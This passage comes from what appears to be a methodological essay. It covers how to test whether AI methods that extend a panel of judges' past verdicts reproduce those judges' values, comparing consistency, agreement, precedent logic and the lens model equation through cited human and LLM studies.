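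Near-copies of other requests produced a facts contrast of −16.7 points, against −30.3 for near-copies of the request itself. The remaining effect fits a higher bar, which would affect any request. But a model's answer can also depend on what a guest's complaint lacks compared with another guest's quite different one, so this result doesn't settle the question either.

*AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* makes a contrast bias more plausible. In this 2024 study, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two Llama 2 models rated how relevant documents were to a search, and earlier documents affected the ratings of all four. Yao and colleagues note that documents received lower scores after highly relevant ones. A more direct test would put deserving cases from an unrelated policy, such as waivers of tax penalties, before the Airbnb request. A contrast bias could still lower approval, but the model would be less likely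 to reject the request for lacking specific features of those cases.

### How judges respond to the same changes

Yao and colleagues treat the written policy as the authority, so they consider a large label effect a fault. But an extension method has to follow the verdicts to some extent, because they are its main evidence of what the judges value. The right size for the effect depends on how the judges would respond.

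Researchers can measure how judges respond to an altered precedent. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, had US federal judges decide an appeal in a war crimes case. They varied whether the precedent favoured upholding the conviction and, though it was legally irrelevant, whether the defendant was sympathetic. The precedent had no detectable effect. Spamann et al. (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, found a barely detectable effect of precedent among 299 judges in seven countries.

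In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an adapted version of the first experiment. A precedent for reversal made it about 22 percentage points less likely to uphold the conviction, and sympathy for the defendant had no significant effect. The 31 human judges were about 35 points more likely to uphold the conviction when the defendant was unsympathetic than when the defendant was sympathetic. GPT-4o therefore followed the law more closely than the judges did, but reproduced their decisions less faithfully. Telling it that sympathy influences real judges, and that it should take sympathy into account, did not produce the sympathy effect seen in the judges.

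With only about eight judges in each version of the case, the estimates for the judges are rough. The precedent also came from an international tribunal, and people may give more weight to their own verdicts.

### Swapping one judge's verdicts for another's

Yao and colleagues' experiment cannot measure fidelity because it had no original judges. The researchers wrote the past cases with an AI assistant and assigned the verdicts from their own reading of the policies. The human answers came from three other people who read the same policies, which gave no direct answer for 35 of the 40 requests. A model's agreement with these three people shows how well it applies a policy, not whether it has learned anyone's values from cases.

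To test fidelity, the same people would decide both the stored cases and the new ones. The researcher would pick close calls by finding cases where the judges disagreed or wavered, and would include some clear cases. At least one version of the test would leave out the written rules, so that the method has to rely on the verdicts. Another would show the stored cases without their verdicts. If the method were then less accurate than with no cases at all, the loss would come from the facts of the cases.

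Replacing judge 7's verdicts with another judge's is more useful here than reversing them, because both judges are real people whose answers to the new cases are known. If judge 7 refused a request and the researcher changes the record to "allow", nobody knows what judge 7 would say about the next case if they had really held that view.

He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, had language models predict which of two AI responses a person had preferred, or whether the person was neutral. The models were given one to eight earlier judgments, either that person's own or other people's. Predictions from the person's own judgments were better by 2.8 points for harmlessness and 4.4 points for helpfulness. The gain is real but small, and the predictions were not significantly better than always guessing the person's most common answer.

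In that comparison, the example cases changed along with the person. On the legal panel, the researcher can keep the cases the same, because all nine judges decided all 500 situations. Suppose judges 2 and 7 disagree on 30 of the 100 held-out cases. The researcher runs the method on those 30 cases twice, once with judge 2's verdicts on the 400 stored cases and once with judge 7's, and scores each run against the judge whose verdicts it used. A method that ignores the verdicts gives the same answers both times, so it matches only one of the two judges on each disputed case. It therefore gets exactly 30 of the 60 answers right, even if its answers depend heavily on the facts of the stored cases.

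A score of 40 means the method switched correctly in ten more cases than it switched wrongly. If it switched correctly in 14 cases and wrongly in four, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The test requires no new verdicts from the judges, and the researcher can repeat it for all 36 pairs of judges on the panel.

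## Consistency compared with agreement

Consistency is much easier to measure than agreement because it doesn't require asking the judges for verdicts on the new cases. A researcher only has to check whether a method's verdicts fit one another and the stored cases. But a perfectly consistent method can still disagree with the judges on most new cases, because the stored cases can fit more than one verdict on each of them.

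### What a past verdict settles

Legal theorists have worked out fairly precisely how far earlier decisions constrain later ones. Horty's *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011) treats precedent as a kind of logic in which earlier decisions bind later courts but leave them some freedom in new circumstances. In the simplest version, the result model, a past verdict binds a new case if every difference between the two makes the new case at least as strong for the side that won the earlier one.

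Suppose four details matter to the legal panel. Two are reasons to give the advice: the user can't afford a lawyer and has to answer a letter within days. Two are reasons to withhold it: the user is a minor and faces a criminal charge. The panel has decided one situation, which had all four details, and its verdict was "allow".

Four details that can each be present or absent make 16 combinations. The panel's earlier verdict determines the answer for the four that include both reasons to allow, because removing a reason to refuse only strengthens the case for allowing. For each of the other 12, either answer is consistent with that verdict. For example, the panel could refuse a user who can afford a lawyer, because one of its reasons for allowing is missing.

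A decision binds more cases if the judges also say which reason decided it. *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* (Horty and Bench-Capon, 2012) develops this into a reason model, in which later decisions must fit earlier judgments about which reasons outweigh which. If the panel had said that the lack of a lawyer was enough by itself, it would outweigh both reasons to refuse, and the panel would have to allow the advice in all eight combinations that include that reason. If the panel had cited the deadline as well, the decision would bind only four, as in the result model. A collection that stores verdicts without reasons therefore leaves more cases open.

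Horty and Bench-Capon also point out the number of reasons on each side should not matter, since one reason can outweigh several. A method that only counts reasons can be consistent and still disagree with judges who care mainly about whether the user can afford a lawyer.

Suppose the stored cases determine the verdict in 30 of the 100 held-out cases, and the judges respect their own precedents. A perfectly consistent method gives the judges' verdict on those 30. On the other 70, the precedents allow either verdict, so the method's overall accuracy can be anywhere from 30% to 100%. If it decides those 70 by coin flip, its accuracy will average 65%.

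A perfectly consistent method can score as low as 30% only if the open cases don't constrain one another. Suppose the reasons for allowing are stronger in case B than in case A, and the judges refuse A and allow B. A method that got both wrong would allow A and refuse B, which is inconsistent. Such constraints raise the minimum somewhat above 30%. If the judges depart from their own precedents, the whole range moves down. With three departures in the 30 bound cases, a perfectly consistent method can score only between 27% and 97%.

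The open cases are also where values matter most. When precedents support several answers equally, as Caputo describes, a judge chooses among them on grounds such as justice or policy. It therefore makes sense to score bound and open cases separately. A high score on the bound cases shows that a method can compare a new case with an old one, which a short computer program can also do once somebody has listed the reasons in each case. Only the open cases can show whether the method has learned how the judges weigh reasons when their earlier verdicts don't settle the answer.

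### When no consistent method can match the judges

Stored verdicts can also conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which one plaintiff wins and another loses despite having more reasons in favour and fewer against. A third case can then fall under both precedents, one requiring a verdict for the plaintiff and the other a verdict for the defendant.

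Any large collection of real verdicts will probably contain such conflicts, if only because judges waver on close cases. Horty and Bench-Capon cite earlier work on how rarely a single theory explains all the cases in a substantial collection. When verdicts conflict, a method can be consistent only by disregarding some of them, and consistency alone doesn't determine which ones. The researcher can ask the judges to decide the conflicting cases again, which may show that one verdict was a slip.

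A panel's majority verdicts can be impossible to reproduce with one set of weights even if every judge on the panel is perfectly consistent. Suppose three judges rank the four details by importance as follows, and each decides a case by its most important detail:

- Judge 1: no lawyer, minor, deadline, criminal charge
- Judge 2: minor, deadline, criminal charge, no lawyer
- Judge 3: deadline, criminal charge, no lawyer, minor

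The table shows their verdicts on four situations that each have one reason to allow and one to refuse.

| Situation | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lawyer, minor | allow | refuse | allow | allow |
| Deadline, minor | refuse | refuse | allow | refuse |
| Deadline, criminal charge | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| No lawyer, criminal charge | allow | refuse | refuse | refuse |

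A method that matched the majority in all four situations would have to give the lack of a lawyer more weight than the user's age, age more than the deadline, the deadline more than the charge, and the charge more than the lack of a lawyer. No set of weights can do that, so a method with fixed weights must disagree with the majority in at least one situation. The reason model is less strict. It doesn't chain comparisons this way, so it allows all four majority verdicts as precedents.

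Legal scholars have studied related problems in courts with several judges since the 1980s. An extension method can avoid the problem simply by predicting each judge separately and then taking the majority. The resulting verdicts will look inconsistent to anyone who expects them to follow a single set of priorities, but they are the panel's verdicts.

### The lens model equation

Precedents only say which verdicts a method may give. When judges give ratings, for example of how appropriate it would be to give the advice, a researcher can measure more directly how much consistency contributes to fidelity. Psychologists who study human judgment use the lens model equation for this:

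r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

They usually compare a person's judgments with an outcome in the world, such as a patient's diagnosis. To test an extension method, the researcher puts the judges' ratings in the place of the outcome and the method's ratings in the place of the person's judgments. The terms then have these meanings:

- r is the correlation between the method's ratings and the judges' ratings on the same cases.
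- Re is the correlation between the judges' ratings and the weighted sum of the case's details that fits them best.
- Rs is the same for the method's ratings. It is 1 if a fixed set of weights reproduces them exactly.
- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is 1 if the method and the judges give the details the same relative weights.
- C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the method shares some of the judges' exceptions to their usual weights.

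The equation follows from splitting each rating into its weighted sum and a remainder. Fitting both sums to the same details by least squares makes each remainder uncorrelated with both sums, so only the product of the two sums and the product of the two remainders are left.

| Method | G | Re | Rs | C | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly consistent, wrong weights | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | – | 0.40 |
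| Less consistent, nearly right weights | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Perfectly consistent, nearly right weights | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | – | 0.72 |
| Nearly right weights, shares some exceptions | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.76 |

The less consistent method in the second row matches the judges better than the perfectly consistent one in the first because its weights are closer to theirs. Greater consistency improves the match in proportion to how close the weights are to the judges'. Raising Rs from 0.8 to 1 adds 0.14 to the correlation when G is 0.9 and 0.08 when G is 0.5. If G is negative, so that the method tends to count details in the wrong direction, greater consistency makes the match worse.

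The last row shows why a low Rs is not always a fault. A method may depart from a weighted sum because it answers at random, or because it makes exceptions, such as treating a criminal charge as decisive only when the user is a minor. If the judges make the same exceptions, the method agrees with them more by departing from the sum. Running the method several times on the same cases distinguishes exceptions from random answers, since exceptions recur and random errors mostly don't.

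G can also be misleadingly high. If nearly all the minors in the collection can't afford a lawyer, a method can put weight on the wrong detail and still produce a weighted sum that correlates well with the judges'. Paired cases that differ only in the user's age would reveal the error. Calculating G also requires the researcher to reduce each case to a list of details, as fitting a decision tree does.

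### Experiments in which consistency and accuracy came apart

If a method gives different verdicts on two versions of a case that the judges would treat alike, one of its verdicts must be wrong. A test of consistency can therefore put an upper limit on accuracy. If a method's verdicts differ in a share f of such pairs, its accuracy over both versions is at most

1 − f/2

A consistency test can at most set an upper limit on how often a method agrees with the original judges. For a method that never changes its verdict, that limit is 100%, and the actual rate of agreement can be anything up to that.

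*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) reports an experiment at Google DeepMind that raised this limit without making the model more accurate. The researchers took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and had a small version of Gemma 4 write eight arguments about each, from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory. The model then compared its own arguments in pairs, and training rewarded the winners. They wanted to know whether a model that learns to argue well also learns to judge well.

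| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options trade places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with the narrator whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable out of five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The first row comes from 680 ambiguous scenarios. The upper limit on accuracy on these scenarios rose from about 93% to about 97%, assuming the order of the options should make no difference. Accuracy on the 709 fables fell by 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.8).

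The fables and the ambiguous scenarios are different tests, so the experiment doesn't show that the verdicts that became more stable also became worse. The researchers also scored the fables against a reference moral, not the verdicts of a group of judges. They trained only one small model, once with each of three variants of the method, although in all three, flips fell and judgment did not improve. The experiment does show that a developer who tracked only the flips would have seen a large improvement and missed everything else in the table.

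De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues count siding with the narrator as a failure of validity, but it is also a kind of inconsistency, because a model that sides with whichever party tells the story gives incompatible verdicts on the same conflict. Training halved one kind of inconsistency, left this one almost unchanged, and increased a third. When the order of two human-written arguments was swapped, the trained model reversed its preference in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training. Anyone who calls a method "consistent" should therefore specify which change in the case left its verdicts the same.

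Consistency under reordering is also easy to produce. Adding four selected examples to the prompt reduced the untrained model's flips to 2.1%, and adding four random examples reduced them to 4.3%. With the selected examples, the model sided with the narrator less often (26.8%) but accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts.

The interview study by Su and colleagues allows a comparison with real people's answers. Its 25 dilemmas included five pairs, each posing one trade-off in two forms, such as whether to give to a local or a global cause. The table shows how often both answers in a pair expressed the same stance, and how often GPT-5 got both of the person's stances right.

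| Source of the answers | Same stance in both | Both of the person's stances right |
|---|---|---|
| The 46 people | 32.6% | – |
| GPT-5 with the full interview | 48.3% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5 with no information about the person | 60.0% | 18.3% |

GPT-5 was more consistent than the people it was predicting, and most consistent when it had no information about them. Giving it a person's interview lowered its consistency by nearly 12 points but hardly changed how often it was right about both of that person's stances. GPT-5 also could not predict who would be consistent, since with the interview it was right 51.3% of the time about whether a person would take the same stance twice.

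People took the same stance in 32.6% of the 230 pairs of answers. Someone choosing at random from the available options would do so in about 29%, and the difference could easily be chance. But this doesn't prove that people contradicted themselves, because they may have seen the two forms as different trade-offs. A person can want to reward contribution in one setting and share equally in another without contradicting themselves. A method that treats the two settings alike will then look more principled than the person and give the wrong answer in one of them.

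The survey simulations by Park and colleagues were more consistent from one run to the next than people were when they answered twice. The correlations the researchers report before and after correcting for noise imply that, on questions with ordered answers, two runs of the best prompted simulation correlated at about 0.95 or higher, compared with 0.76 for people who answered two weeks apart. The comparison slightly favours the simulation, because people's views could change during those two weeks, while nothing happened between runs to change the simulation's answers. But the simulation gave the same answer as the person only 72.8% of the time, so many of the answers it repeated were wrong.

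The simulated answers were also too consistent with one another. The table shows the average strength of the correlations between pairs of survey questions, and between people's attitudes and their political ideology.

| Source of the answers | Between questions | With ideology | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation from demographics | 0.36 | 0.57 | 60.4% |
| Simulation from interview and survey | 0.21 | 0.38 | 72.8% |
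| The people themselves | 0.12 | 0.26 | – |

Noise in people's answers weakens the correlations between those answers, but correcting for it raises the 0.12 only to about 0.16. Real people hold combinations of views that the simulations fail to reproduce. The simulation with the most coherent answers in the table was the less accurate one, because it relied on what people of a given age, race and party typically think.

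Incoherence does not show that a method matches the judges either. The simulation based on a short self-description written by each participant gave the least correlated answers of all the simulations, but Park and colleagues attribute this to noise, and its accuracy was only 59.7%. To match a group of judges, a method has to be about as coherent as they are, and on the same questions.

### When a model of the judge beats the judge

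Research on human judgment suggests that extra consistency can improve judgments. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg reported on 29 clinicians who had judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a weighted sum of the test scores to each clinician's judgments. For most of the clinicians, this formula matched the patients' actual diagnoses better than the clinician's own judgments did. Robyn Dawes similarly found that a formula fitted to a graduate admissions committee's ratings predicted students' later performance better than the ratings themselves did.

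The lens model equation explains how a formula that imitates a clinician can predict diagnoses better than the clinician does. Here the diagnosis takes the place of the judges' ratings, and the clinician takes the place of the method. Suppose G and Re are both 0.7, Rs is 0.8 and C is 0. The clinician's judgments then correlate with the diagnoses at 0.39. The formula applies the clinician's weights without the errors caused by tiredness and distraction, so its Rs is 1 and its correlation is 0.49.

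Supporters of this view can say the same about values. If judge 7 refuses a request late in the day that they would have allowed in the morning, an assistant that reproduces the refusal does not help judge 7. A method more consistent than the judge may, on this view, represent the judge's values better than the judge's own verdicts do.

But the formula predicts better than the clinician only if the clinician's departures from it are mostly noise. If C is 0.3 in the example, the clinician's exceptions contain real information about the patients, and the clinician's correlation rises to 0.52, above the formula's 0.49. Goldberg and Dawes could tell which was the case because they could check the predictions against diagnoses and later performance. The legal panel's verdicts don't predict anything of that kind, so when judge 7 departs from the formula, no later event can prove either of them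 right.

Dawes later found that formulas with randomly chosen weights predicted outcomes about as well as formulas fitted to the judges, as long as each detail counted in the right direction. So a formula can beat a judge without having captured that judge's priorities. This is useful for predicting diagnoses, but an assistant that is supposed to act on judge 7's values needs to capture those priorities.

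Part of the argument still holds without an outside outcome, because a method that always gives a wavering judge's usual verdict removes noise. A researcher can test whether the method does this by having the judge reconsider the cases where they disagreed, mixed with other cases and without seeing the method's answers.

Suppose the method disagrees with judge 7 on 50 cases, and that judge 7 gives their usual verdict 86% of the time. If all 50 disagreements were slips by the judge, the new answers would match the method in about 43 cases. If all 50 were exceptions that the method had missed, they would match it in about seven. If they match it in 20, then the share of slips, x, follows from

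0.86x + 0.14(1 − x) = 0.40

which gives about 36%. In that case, the method is right to override judge 7's first answer in about 18 of the 50 cases, and in the other 32 it replaces a settled exception with a tidier rule that judge 7 doesn't hold.

### What could stand in for an outcome

The judges' verdicts after reflection are the closest thing to an outside outcome to check value judgments against. Judges could decide the held-out cases quickly, then again weeks later with more time and the best arguments on both sides. The researcher would check whether the method's verdicts or the quick ones were closer to these reflective verdicts. If the method's were closer, that would be evidence that its extra consistency is an improvement by the judges' own standards.

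It takes many cases to establish a difference of this kind. Suppose the method matches judge 7's reflective verdict on 88 of 100 cases and the judge's quick verdict matches it on 82. Only the method is right on 14 cases, and only the quick verdict is right on 8. The margin of error on the six-point difference is then about nine points, and it would take about 230 cases for a difference of that size to exceed it. The researcher should also compare the method with the judge's most common answer from three quick rounds. Using the most common answer removes some of the noise without any model, so a method that does no better only saves the judge some time.

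Reflection is also an imperfect standard. Reflective verdicts can depend on which arguments the researcher presents and in what order, and judges may tire of a case or be swayed by the more eloquent side. In the study of sacrificial dilemmas, people who changed a rating once were more likely to change it again, so a later answer is not necessarily more considered. Before treating reflective verdicts as the target, the researcher should ask for some of them again to check that they are more stable than quick ones.

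Asking judges whether they endorse the method's answer takes less work than collecting blind verdicts, which judges give before seeing any answer. The judges read the case and the method's verdict, perhaps with its reasons, and say whether they accept it. Unlike a blind verdict, this can reveal cases where the method's answer reflects a detail the judge overlooked and the judge sincerely prefers that answer on seeing it.

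But endorsement is much weaker evidence that the judge would have given the same verdict. On a close case, a judge may find either answer acceptable and approve whichever one they see. They may defer to a confident answer, or accept it because disagreeing takes more effort. The method can also persuade a judge with reasons the judge would not have used. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues warn that their training taught the model to argue for any assigned ethical theory in the same confident style, so it could produce convincing justifications for a verdict somebody had chosen in advance.

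A researcher can estimate how often judges would endorse whichever answer they were shown by giving them the method's answer in a random half of the cases and the opposite answer, with equally well-written reasons, in the rest. Suppose judges accept 90% of the method's answers and 70% of the opposite ones. Since the two halves are comparable, the judges would accept both answers in at least 60% of cases (90 + 70 − 100). Most of the 90% therefore comes from cases in which they would also have accepted the opposite answer, so that figure alone overstates their agreement with the method.

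Blind verdicts avoid this because the judge hasn't seen the method's answer. They should come first, since a judge can't give a blind verdict after reading that answer. Where the blind verdict and the method's answer differ, the researcher can show judge 7 the method's reasons in half of the cases and ask only for a second look in the others. If judge 7 switches in 12 of 25 cases with the reasons and in 5 of 25 without them, the reasons probably account for about seven of the switches. Another blind round some weeks later would show how many of the switches last.
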